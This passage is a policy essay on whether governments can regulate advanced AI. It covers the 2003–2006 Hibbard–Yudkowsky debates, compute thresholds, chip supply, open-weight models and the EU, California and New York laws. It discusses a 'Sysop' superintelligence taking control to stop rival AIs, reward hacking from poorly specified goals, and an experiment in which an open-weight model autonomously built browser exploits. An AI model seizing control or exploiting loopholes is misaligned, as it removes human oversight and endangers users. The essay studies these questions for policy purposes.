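Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that such early work would help. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), he compared the situation to a bomb that nobody present understands, with a bomb squad that might be on its way. He argued that people can know so little about bombs that their ideas won't help the squad, and that they should work on something else. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, replied that intelligence was obviously "highly explosive", since human intelligence had already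 disrupted the planet. His reply gives a reason to worry about AI, but doesn't show that people who know little about it can help.

Yudkowsky saw a different problem with funding. He wrote that if the Gates Foundation suddenly offered a hundred million dollars for research on Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would start rewriting their grant proposals to look relevant. He believed that outstanding work in any field takes about ten years of effort, so people had to start training long before anyone urgently needed them. This supports funding a few committed researchers early, and it counts against the idea that a government could wait until the danger was obvious and then buy a lead.

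The safe project also has to spend time on safety work that careless rivals can skip. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected this handicap to be small. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on friendliness. If friendliness work adds a tenth to a five-year project, it finishes six months later. Yudkowsky thought differences in funding or researchers' ability would usually matter more.

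His estimate covered the time needed for programming but not the time needed to work out what to program. He acknowledged that friendliness might require very deep understanding, and by 2008 he was describing getting it right the first time as a task of "extreme difficulty". If a safe project needs ten years of theory before it can begin, a careless rival can finish first even if the extra programming takes only a few months.

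Yudkowsky's estimate also held only if developers lacked an enormous amount of computing power. With that much power, they could create AI by directed evolution, in which a computer generates many variants and keeps the best. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that ignored it would win. A safe project would also have less freedom to pause and check its work as its AI improved. Yudkowsky advised keeping these pauses short compared with the gap between projects, so a developer with a three-month lead could not safely spend a year on tests. Long tests would therefore require either a very large lead or someone to restrain the rivals.

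### What happens after the safe system arrives

Even if the safe project clearly won, other people would still be free to build unsafe systems later. Hibbard (2006) raised this problem in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an email sent on 10 May. He observed that Yudkowsky was clear about both the need for a particular friendly design and his contempt for government regulation to enforce it. He asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react", and, if not, how anyone would enforce the design except through government.

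Persuasion, which the institute was already trying with other projects, leaves some developers unconvinced, so it works only where a friendly majority can protect everyone from the rest. McGinnis hoped that friendly systems would help people find defences, but if a defence means stopping someone from building a dangerous AI, a government still has to find that person and act.

The first-mover effect is a more direct answer to Hibbard. Yudkowsky (2006) describes it in a chapter he had drafted by the end of that August. If the first AI is friendly and powerful enough, it can prevent hostile systems from appearing or doing harm, so no government needs to enforce the design. This is close to the takeover Hibbard had asked about, except that the AI would be in charge rather than the institute.

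Yudkowsky had already described how such an AI might operate in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. His "Sysop" was a superintelligence that would act as the operating system for the whole solar system. He thought something like it was probably necessary, because if people kept creating independent superintelligences, one of them would eventually be an aggressor. The Sysop would let people do almost anything they liked but would step in if they tried to harm others. It would be present even on an Earth reserved for people who wanted to live without advanced technology, to ensure that nobody "creates a tormentable AI on their home computer", though he hoped its presence there would be unobtrusive.

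That is the fifth level of monitoring, carried out by a machine. Yudkowsky objected much less to an AI having such power because he believed that humans abuse power for evolutionary reasons, which would not apply to a properly designed machine. He presented the Sysop as his personal opinion and wanted a Friendly AI to decide for itself whether the arrangement was a good idea. If the AI decided against it, people would still need another way to stop the next dangerous project.

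## Could anyone name a rule that could be enforced?

Yudkowsky had a standing challenge for people who wanted governments to regulate AI. "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", he wrote on 26 May 2003. Enforcing the regulation also had to make a safe outcome more likely. He said no one had yet met the challenge. Three days later, Hibbard (2003) posted an answer in an email with the subject line *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

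### Rich owners or careless builders

The two men had been arguing since 9 May, when Hibbard, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. He expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas and wealthy organisations to get hold of them, by hiring the researchers, buying the work or seizing it. The most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Companies would build them to pursue profit, and governments to pursue political and military power. Hibbard wanted a public agency to monitor AI development under rules he compared to those for cars, household chemicals and pollution.

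Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that the danger was accident rather than greed. He thought that anyone selfish enough to want a superintelligence for private ends would understand too little to control it, so people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He again doubted that officials could judge a design, and added that even he could not write guidelines that would protect a project unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to write the same ones. Hibbard answered that government workers already regulate the design of nuclear power stations, and that he had never called the job simple.

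They did agree that the largest computers were the most dangerous. Yudkowsky thought so because people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it. This is a good reason to restrict large computers, though Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in 2003. An official could restrict them without judging anyone's theory of friendliness.

### Hibbard's draft

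Hibbard's regulation would apply to any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine would have to start out with human happiness as its only "reinforcement value", the quantity it learns to increase. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the program's output would serve as the machine's reward.

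Hibbard wanted N to be high enough to spare ordinary computing and low enough to exclude intelligence significantly greater than a human's. He guessed 10^15, based on various experts' opinions. Harmless learning systems above the limit could get an exemption after inspection, and courts would settle disputes.

He described a strict and a less strict way to enforce this. Under the strict one, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit. It would resemble the Manhattan Project and could include several competing designs. Its huge resources would attract talented people who might otherwise join an outlaw project. Under the less strict one, the government would also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

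Hibbard looked to chips and people to catch illegal projects. He noted that chip factories were less widespread than chips. The computer industry was then discussing a scheme to build copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed that scheme but wanted to use the same method to make powerful chips stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate. Alternatively, manufacturers could sell powerful chips only to inspected server centres. These controls would begin at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N for a single chip (10^12 or 10^11 operations per second). He thought 10^12 was plenty for home use and roughly the point where Moore's law would run out.

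A chip that switches itself off does not need to send an authority any information about its owner. Hibbard's scheme could therefore have covered ordinary computers without the surveillance that Yudkowsky's side expected, though it would still have limited what people could do with their own machines. Designers of modern chip controls have taken up similar ideas.

The police would also recruit informers. Hibbard argued that an ambitious project needs many people, and that members of outlaw groups take bribes and betray each other in feuds. International treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, with inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

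"Enforcement is a hard problem", Hibbard admitted, and he said he had no practical experience of politics or police work. He also listed three "wild cards" that could upset the plan:

- A new technology lets anyone with $100 million make devices that perform 10^30 operations per second.
- An AI project reaches human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second.
- Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hires brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

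The consoles would have exposed a gap in the draft. Together they would nominally have exceeded N six times over, but none would have contained the automatic switch, because each performed about 6 billion operations per second, below even the lower chip limit. Hibbard said of such cases that no plan can cover every contingency and that policy would have to adapt.

He took some comfort that enforcement would have to last only until the singularity, when machine intelligence starts to grow extremely fast. After that, the safe AIs could deal with the problem. Yudkowsky's Sysop was meant to do much the same. Both men were relying on the first superintelligence to restrain later ones, but they disagreed about who should build it and how.

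### The happiness goal

Yudkowsky objected to the goal that the rule would impose. As Hibbard (2003) quotes him in a reply of 30 May, a drug that kept people blissful would satisfy it, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He expected the AI to seem safe until it had the power to replace people. An inspector could therefore test it for years and see nothing wrong.

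Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn that human happiness depends on things like family life, freedom, friends and good health. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He also argued that Yudkowsky's objection applied to any "grounded" goal, meaning one defined by things a machine can sense. He said the institute's guidelines avoided the objection only by leaving their value words undefined, which let developers interpret them in any convenient way.

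The argument resumed in 2006, after Yudkowsky suggested in a draft book chapter that Hibbard's AI might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory, because it assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the AI could easily tell them apart and might still classify both as happiness. He cited a possibly apocryphal story about an army program meant to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, which instead learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. A far larger network trained on the same photographs could have made the same mistake.

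Yudkowsky had the better argument. Intelligence helps a machine work out what its designers wanted, but the machine won't necessarily adopt their wishes as its own goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the dispute and accepts that counting smileys hardly looks like superintelligence. It adds that poorly specified goals are a real problem in AI because systems exploit loopholes to collect reward without doing the intended task, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking.

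Yudkowsky (2003) blamed democracy as well as the design, writing that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". But a computer scientist had made this mistake without Congress being involved, and he could have made it just as easily while leading a well-funded research project.

The objection therefore counts as much against a government-funded favoured path as against regulation. Officials who write a goal into the conditions of a grant have to define it as carefully as they would in a law, and if they leave the goal to the researchers, they still have to recognise a safe approach in advance. Hibbard's strict version would have combined the two policies by giving one government project a monopoly and telling it which goal to use.

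Neither man's design lasted long. By 2004 Hibbard had decided that an AI should keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, so if Congress had passed his draft, the law would have required a method that its author abandoned within about a year. Yudkowsky had also replaced his definition of friendliness by then, and in June 2006 he called *Creating Friendly AI* "a legitimate example of what not to do" (Yudkowsky 2006). A research project can at least change its design faster than a legislature can amend a law, but that helps only if somebody finds the mistake before the AI becomes too powerful to correct.

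### A limit that shrank to one chip

The other half of Hibbard's rule, the limit on computing speed, was much easier to check, but in 2003 it would have affected nobody. The limit was about 25 times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's Earth Simulator. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in a facility like one he linked to, which performed 4 × 10^13 operations per second, about the same as the Earth Simulator.

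In June 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to reach 10^15 operations per second, according to the TOP500 ranking (2008). *No Surprise* (Ferguson, 2008) reported that it cost $100 million. It ran on a version of the PlayStation 3's processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Playstation 3 Processor Powers The World's First Petaflop Supercomputer*. Dangerous chips can therefore be hard to separate from chips used in toys.

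A single H100, which costs about $30,000, now runs at almost exactly the speed Hibbard proposed as the limit for an entire system. Scher and colleagues put 16 of them at 15,824 trillion operations per second, or 0.99 × 10^15 each. Hibbard's limit for individual chips would be even less practical today, because a very good home graphics card performs about 10^14 operations per second, at least 100 times that limit.

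The comparison between Roadrunner and an H100 is not quite fair, because their speeds are measured on different operations. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, while AI developers can use shorter, less precise ones. By Nvidia's figures, an H100 performs 3.4 × 10^13 ordinary operations per second on 64-bit numbers, but up to 4 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers if it can skip some of the work. The same chip could therefore be far below Hibbard's limit or well above it, depending on which figure is used. In October 2025 Nvidia began selling a $3,999 desktop computer that nominally reaches 10^15 operations per second, although Notebookcheck notes that this figure is for 4-bit numbers and depends on skipping work. Scher and colleagues deal with the problem by multiplying the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, and set a separate limit on memory.

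Faster chips do not make a fixed limit less safe. Today's largest training runs would still be illegal under Hibbard's rule, since a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs a system about 12,000 times faster than he allowed. But a rule that was once light would now be intrusive, because it would cover universities, small companies and some hobbyists as well as governments with supercomputers.

Better methods have the opposite effect. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a machine running at Hibbard's limit would have needed ten years. Suppose the compute needed for that level of ability has since fallen by a factor of three each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite. After six years, the same machine would need only about five days. This is a rough extrapolation, and real chips never run at full speed for long, but it shows how a fixed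 limit can come to restrict too much equipment while also allowing systems that are too capable. A regulator who raises the limit to spare ordinary users also allows even more capable systems.

Hibbard's limit is especially awkward because it measures speed rather than total work, so a developer could stay below it and run the machine for longer. Thresholds in current laws usually count the total operations in a training run.

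### Sudden or gradual arrival

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who led the Novamente project, thought people disagreed about regulation because they had different expectations about how quickly AI would improve. As Hibbard quotes him, some expected a "hard takeoff", in which a radical insight lets one AI improve itself very quickly. Others expected a "soft takeoff", in which AI improves gradually, leaving time for regulation and peer review. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

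Hibbard thought real machine intelligence was decades away and that the singularity would follow years or decades later. He expected politicians to act once machines began to surprise and frighten the public with their intelligence, and he considered regulation before then counterproductive. This plan would be disastrous if AI arrived suddenly, because officials would still be drafting the law when they needed it. A hardware limit already in force could help whether AI arrived suddenly or gradually, but only a gradual arrival would give officials time to learn from small failures and adjust the limit.

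Yudkowsky was concerned with AIs that could rapidly improve themselves. He wrote that he might leave other powerful computer programs to "ordinary politics", so he and Hibbard were partly arguing about different machines. Progress since then has been gradual enough for governments to debate bills and pass laws, which favours Hibbard's forecast so far. But progress could still speed up sharply once AI can do most AI research itself.

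### What Hibbard got right, and what each man wanted later

Hibbard was right about who would own the most powerful systems. Wealthy companies now train them in data centres that cost billions of dollars. These companies offer chatbots that many people treat as friends, and which resemble the AIs he warned about, with "close personal relations with huge numbers of people". He also saw that chip factories would be easier to control than chips, and that important algorithms would not stay secret from powerful organisations.

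He did not foresee how fast a single chip would become, or how modern AI would learn. Language models first learn to predict text, so his requirement that happiness come first would have outlawed every language model above the limit. He also defined learning as a change in a system's responses over time. A finished model with fixed weights arguably does not learn by this definition, so anyone could have run a dangerous one on a large computer without breaking the rule.

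Hibbard later worried more about enforcement, writing in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that safety constraints on several competing AIs might be difficult to enforce, while a single system would have absolute power over humanity and would tempt people to abuse it. He called the choice "a real dilemma" and wanted the design and management of advanced AI to be open to the public. In 2019 he still asked for mandatory standards, but above all he wanted developers to disclose how their systems work and what they use them for, which is a much easier rule to write than one about happiness.

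Yudkowsky has since proposed his own rule, with Nate Soares, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which accompanies their 2025 book. They would make it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, alongside a ban on research. Their limit is roughly eight times the one Hibbard guessed in 2003. They would rather set it too low and hold up some interesting projects than set it too high and risk everyone's lives. Their rule does not mention an AI's goals, so it avoids the objection that defeated Hibbard's. They accept that it will not work forever, because people could study existing models and invent methods that need much less computing power.

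## Is the computing power for advanced AI still cheap and widespread?

The argument against regulation begins with the claim that anyone can get the inputs to advanced AI. Whether this is true of computing power depends on the price of an operation and how many operations a developer needs. The price has kept falling since 2001, as Yudkowsky expected, but the number of operations in a frontier training run has grown much faster than the price has fallen.

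### What a frontier model costs to train

The largest known training run used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data published this estimate in December 2026, using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Larger runs may exist, because Epoch has no figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest. Since 2010, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, or more than two million-fold over a decade.

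Training Astra would take roughly 650 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a plausible rate in practice. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.3 billion, and finishing in 100 days would require about 270,000 chips. A developer using newer chips would need fewer of them, so these figures only indicate the scale.

Developers pay for experiments and for serving customers as well as for the final training run. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of its 2025 compute went to research and training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

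### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the world's AI chips in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In August, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that about 60 very large data centres, a few of them unfinished, accounted for about 12 million, or 27 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 44 million. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the stock is clearly growing fast.

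AI chips are therefore no longer scarce in absolute terms. By the calculation above, 44 million H100-equivalents could train about 160 models of Astra's size at once. So far, though, growth in the supply of chips has made their ownership more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

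If the remaining share is still 29 per cent, it comes to nearly 13 million H100-equivalents, enough for dozens of frontier runs. But it is split among smaller cloud companies, governments, universities and other firms, and somebody would have to gather hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, or link them very well, for a single run.

Most of the hardware is also in one country. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. China's share of the chips is larger, about 18 per cent, but it relies more on weaker chips, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report.

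### Four properties that make compute governable

Concentrated ownership helps a regulator only if the regulator can find the chips and affect who gets them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it can be detected, measured and withheld from users, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

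**Frontier training uses too much electricity to hide easily.** An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. The 270,000 chips in the example would need about 380 megawatts, as much as 300,000 average American homes. Outsiders can find sites of this size even in a secretive country. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that a campus in Inner Mongolia had up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI. They put its computing power at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

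Small sites are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. That many chips need only about 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building. Satellite images can therefore reveal a new frontier project, but they can't be used to find every chip.

Computing power is **excludable** because a supplier can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, but exclusion is imperfect. Trade data suggest that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that sum would buy 75,000 to 100,000 H100s. This is about 0.2 per cent of the world's stock, but a single buyer with all of them could complete a run of more than 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A regulator would also have to watch rentals, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very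 little of the hardware they use.

Sastry and colleagues write that computing power is **quantifiable**, meaning that people can easily measure, report and verify it. Data centre operators can do this, but outsiders currently have to guess, so Epoch AI can say only that Google DeepMind was probably using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A duty to report would remove much of this uncertainty. Deciding what to count would be harder, because most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

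A few companies supply most of the computing power for AI. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of all AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. These companies design their chips, but TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them. To print the finest patterns on a chip, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. A new factory for advanced chips costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build, so no criminal group could set up its own supply.

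A large state might learn to make AI chips as well and in as large numbers as TSMC, and foreign suppliers would then lose their influence over it. China already makes AI chips but has not reached that level. Cottier and Bye expect the Horinger campus to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

Sastry and colleagues do not claim that these properties hold for all computing, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. The limits they list for their approach include better algorithms, better hardware and specialised dangerous models that need little compute.

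### Could phones and home computers do the work?

A developer who could not get AI chips might try to use ordinary devices instead. The AI Futures Project estimated in its Plan A scenario that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten comments that the Chinese government might barely be able to organise this but could not do it secretly.

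The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent of the world's devices amounts to hundreds of millions, far more than a calculation based on home computers with very good graphics cards. On paper, 116,000 of these computers could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and Astra's run would take about 1.1 million. But that calculation assumes no time is lost to slow home connections, and most phones and laptops are far less powerful. The true requirement lies between the two figures and depends on how far engineers can reduce the communication between devices.

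Decentralised training has made some progress, but on a small scale. When Astral Codex Ten discussed Plan A in 2026, the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the size of a frontier run. That is roughly 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, about what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The decentralised run used dedicated AI chips in different places rather than phones or laptops. An authority that controlled chip sales would still have had some influence over such a project, but one that only inspected large buildings could have missed it.

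Consumer hardware is improving slowly compared with AI chips. At current growth rates, the computing power of the world's phones and computers will not double until the mid-2030s. Better methods may matter much more. If the compute needed for today's frontier capability falls by a factor of three each year, the share of devices needed will drop from 5 to 10 per cent now to 0.02 to 0.04 per cent after five years. That is about 1.6 million to 3.3 million of the world's eight billion devices, and criminals have hijacked networks of that size. They would still have to make slow, unreliable machines work together, so five years is closer to an early estimate than a likely one.

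### Finished models spread faster than chips

Most people who want an advanced AI system can download an open-weight model instead of training one, and the best of these are not far behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of test scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has shown no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

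Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how the model will do on new tasks. Raschka also notes that AI companies may reach a score privately before they release a model. The gap between the models anyone can download and those the leading companies have is therefore probably longer than three months, but still shorter than the time a legislature usually takes to pass a law.

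Training is still expensive, despite the short lag. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, according to Astral Codex Ten, so they exist because a few large companies choose to give them away. A government could influence those companies without monitoring people's laptops, but it could not recall the copies that people already have.

The best open-weight models are too big for an ordinary home computer but do not need a large data centre. A model with a trillion weights, each compressed to half a byte, would need 500 gigabytes of memory plus some working space. Seven H100s have 560 gigabytes. That is fewer than half the chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $14 an hour.

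Such a model can already do harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes repaired and then, without human help, built webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers ran the test offline. They could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome browser, though they thought a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

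The price of using AI is also falling quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is the price of running a model rather than training one, so it is weak evidence about who can build the next frontier system. But it means that a task an attacker can barely afford this year may cost a tenth as much next year.

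### When would an individual be able to train today's best model?

The cost of training to a fixed level of capability falls for two reasons: methods improve and chips get cheaper. Let C be the cost today, *a* the factor by which better methods reduce the necessary compute each year, and *h* the factor by which the price of an operation falls each year. After *t* years, the cost is:

C ÷ (a × h)^t

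With illustrative values of C = $1 billion, a = 3 and h = 1.4, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year and reaches $10,000, which many individuals could afford, in about 8 years. If methods stopped improving (a = 1), it would take about 34 years. Most of the fall therefore comes from better methods rather than better hardware, which is why some people who want to control chips also want limits on research.

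Two of these values are close to current estimates. Astra's final run cost roughly $1.3 billion, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the chip price per FLOP falls by 30 per cent a year, which makes *h* about 1.43. The value of *a* is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table shows how long the fall from $1 billion would take at each rate.

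| Yearly gain from better methods (*a*) | Where the figure comes from | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No further progress | 19 | 32 |
| 2 | Low estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Low estimate in *The Closing Window* | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | High estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3 | 5 |
| 60 | High estimate in *The Closing Window* | 1.6 | 2.6 |

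Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to a factor of 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Epoch's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about 3, but for the cost of running models rather than training them.

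The figure of 60 instead measures how quickly followers can match something that already exists. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at each level of ability on an index of test scores and traces how the smallest amount of training compute that reached it has fallen over time. Followers have advantages that the pioneer did not, such as the chance to train on a stronger model's answers, and these advantages are what a regulator has to worry about. But the average depends on the author's subjective weights for the different levels, and a small model that matches an older one on tests may not match it at everything else. It is better to treat 60 as a warning about how bad things could be for a regulator than as a forecast.

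The figure of 3 may also be too high for someone with little equipment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers adopted the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and learned to better balance model size with the amount of data. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so a company with a huge data centre gained more from them than a person with a few chips. If future improvements work the same way, training at home will take longer to catch up than the table suggests.

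The starting cost has a fairly small effect. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 goes to research and training, as in 2025, and a newcomer had to repeat all of that spending, C would be $25 billion. With *a* at 3, that adds only about two years. A newcomer would probably have to repeat much less, because researchers publish many of their methods and it could skip the experiments that failed.

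The short lag of open-weight models is some evidence that followers catch up faster than the middle of the table implies. With *a* at 3, a tenfold fall in cost takes 19 months. If a $100 million open-weight model matches a closed one that cost $1 billion three months earlier, the formula leaves something out, and copying from the stronger model is an obvious candidate. The comparison is uncertain because companies rarely disclose what a particular model cost, and the closed model may have cost much less than $1 billion.

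### For which systems is the premise false?

The computing power needed to train the most capable model at any given time is neither cheap nor widespread, and it has become less so every year. Training compute has been growing about 4.3-fold a year while the price of an operation has been falling about 1.4-fold, so the cost of a leading training run has been tripling each year, and only a few companies and states can afford to keep up.

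Compute for the largest training runs cannot keep growing this fast for very long. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs could use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if they keep growing fivefold a year. If the largest run costs $1 billion at the start of that period, its 2030 counterpart would cost about $500 billion, even with chips getting 30 per cent cheaper each year. Growth will probably slow before that, and the leaders' advantage in compute will then start to shrink.

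The premise is false now for training a new system to the level of today's best models, but it will probably become true. On the estimates from 2 to 6, an organisation with $1 million would have to wait roughly three to seven years, and an individual with $10,000 roughly five to eleven. *The Closing Window* warns that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Since $10,000 buys a few such cards, the last column of the table also roughly indicates when that could happen, if models as capable as today's best turned out to be dangerous enough.

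The computing power for older AI capabilities is already cheap and widespread. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, training a model as capable as GPT-3 now costs less than $1,000 in chip rental.

The computing power for advanced AI is still cheap and widespread when people can download a model, because they don't have to train it. A regulator can decide who builds the next frontier model, but it can't control who uses a downloadable one such as GLM 5.3 to attack a browser.

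## What do existing laws achieve without intrusive monitoring?

Several governments already regulate frontier AI developers without monitoring personal computers. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to describe their safety measures and report serious accidents. The United States also restricts exports of AI chips, which is the closest thing so far to a real test of hardware tracking.

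### Three laws for the largest developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they can give this notice before training ends. The Commission's AI Office can then demand information or open an investigation.

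California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a compute threshold ten times higher. It counts the compute used for later refinements as well as for the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model.

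New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles the California law because Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if the legislature brought it closer to California's. She and the legislators dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". They kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and a new office that developers will pay for to oversee compliance.

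| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
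| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run on H100s would cost about $140 million at California's threshold and about $14 million at the EU's. Companies that spend this much do so deliberately, and they have offices, bank accounts and customers. Regulators can therefore rely on developers' reports, the least intrusive of the five levels of monitoring, although the EU can also investigate. None of the three laws requires a licence for a data centre or a training run.

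California's law also protects some whistleblowers, as Bill Joy wanted in 2000. A developer may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents for reporting, with good reason, a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### Companies that write their own rules

SB 53 leaves it to developers to specify a safe design, which avoids one of Yudkowsky's objections to regulation, that officials don't know enough to do so. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework or for misleading the public about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the aim as generating evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies.

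The weakness of this approach is that a company can write a vague framework, or weaken a strict one as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach in February 2026. It said that OpenAI had released a model that reached the company's own "high risk" level for cybersecurity, apparently without the safeguards its framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. Such disputes are about what a company promised, which a court can judge more easily than whether an AI is safe.

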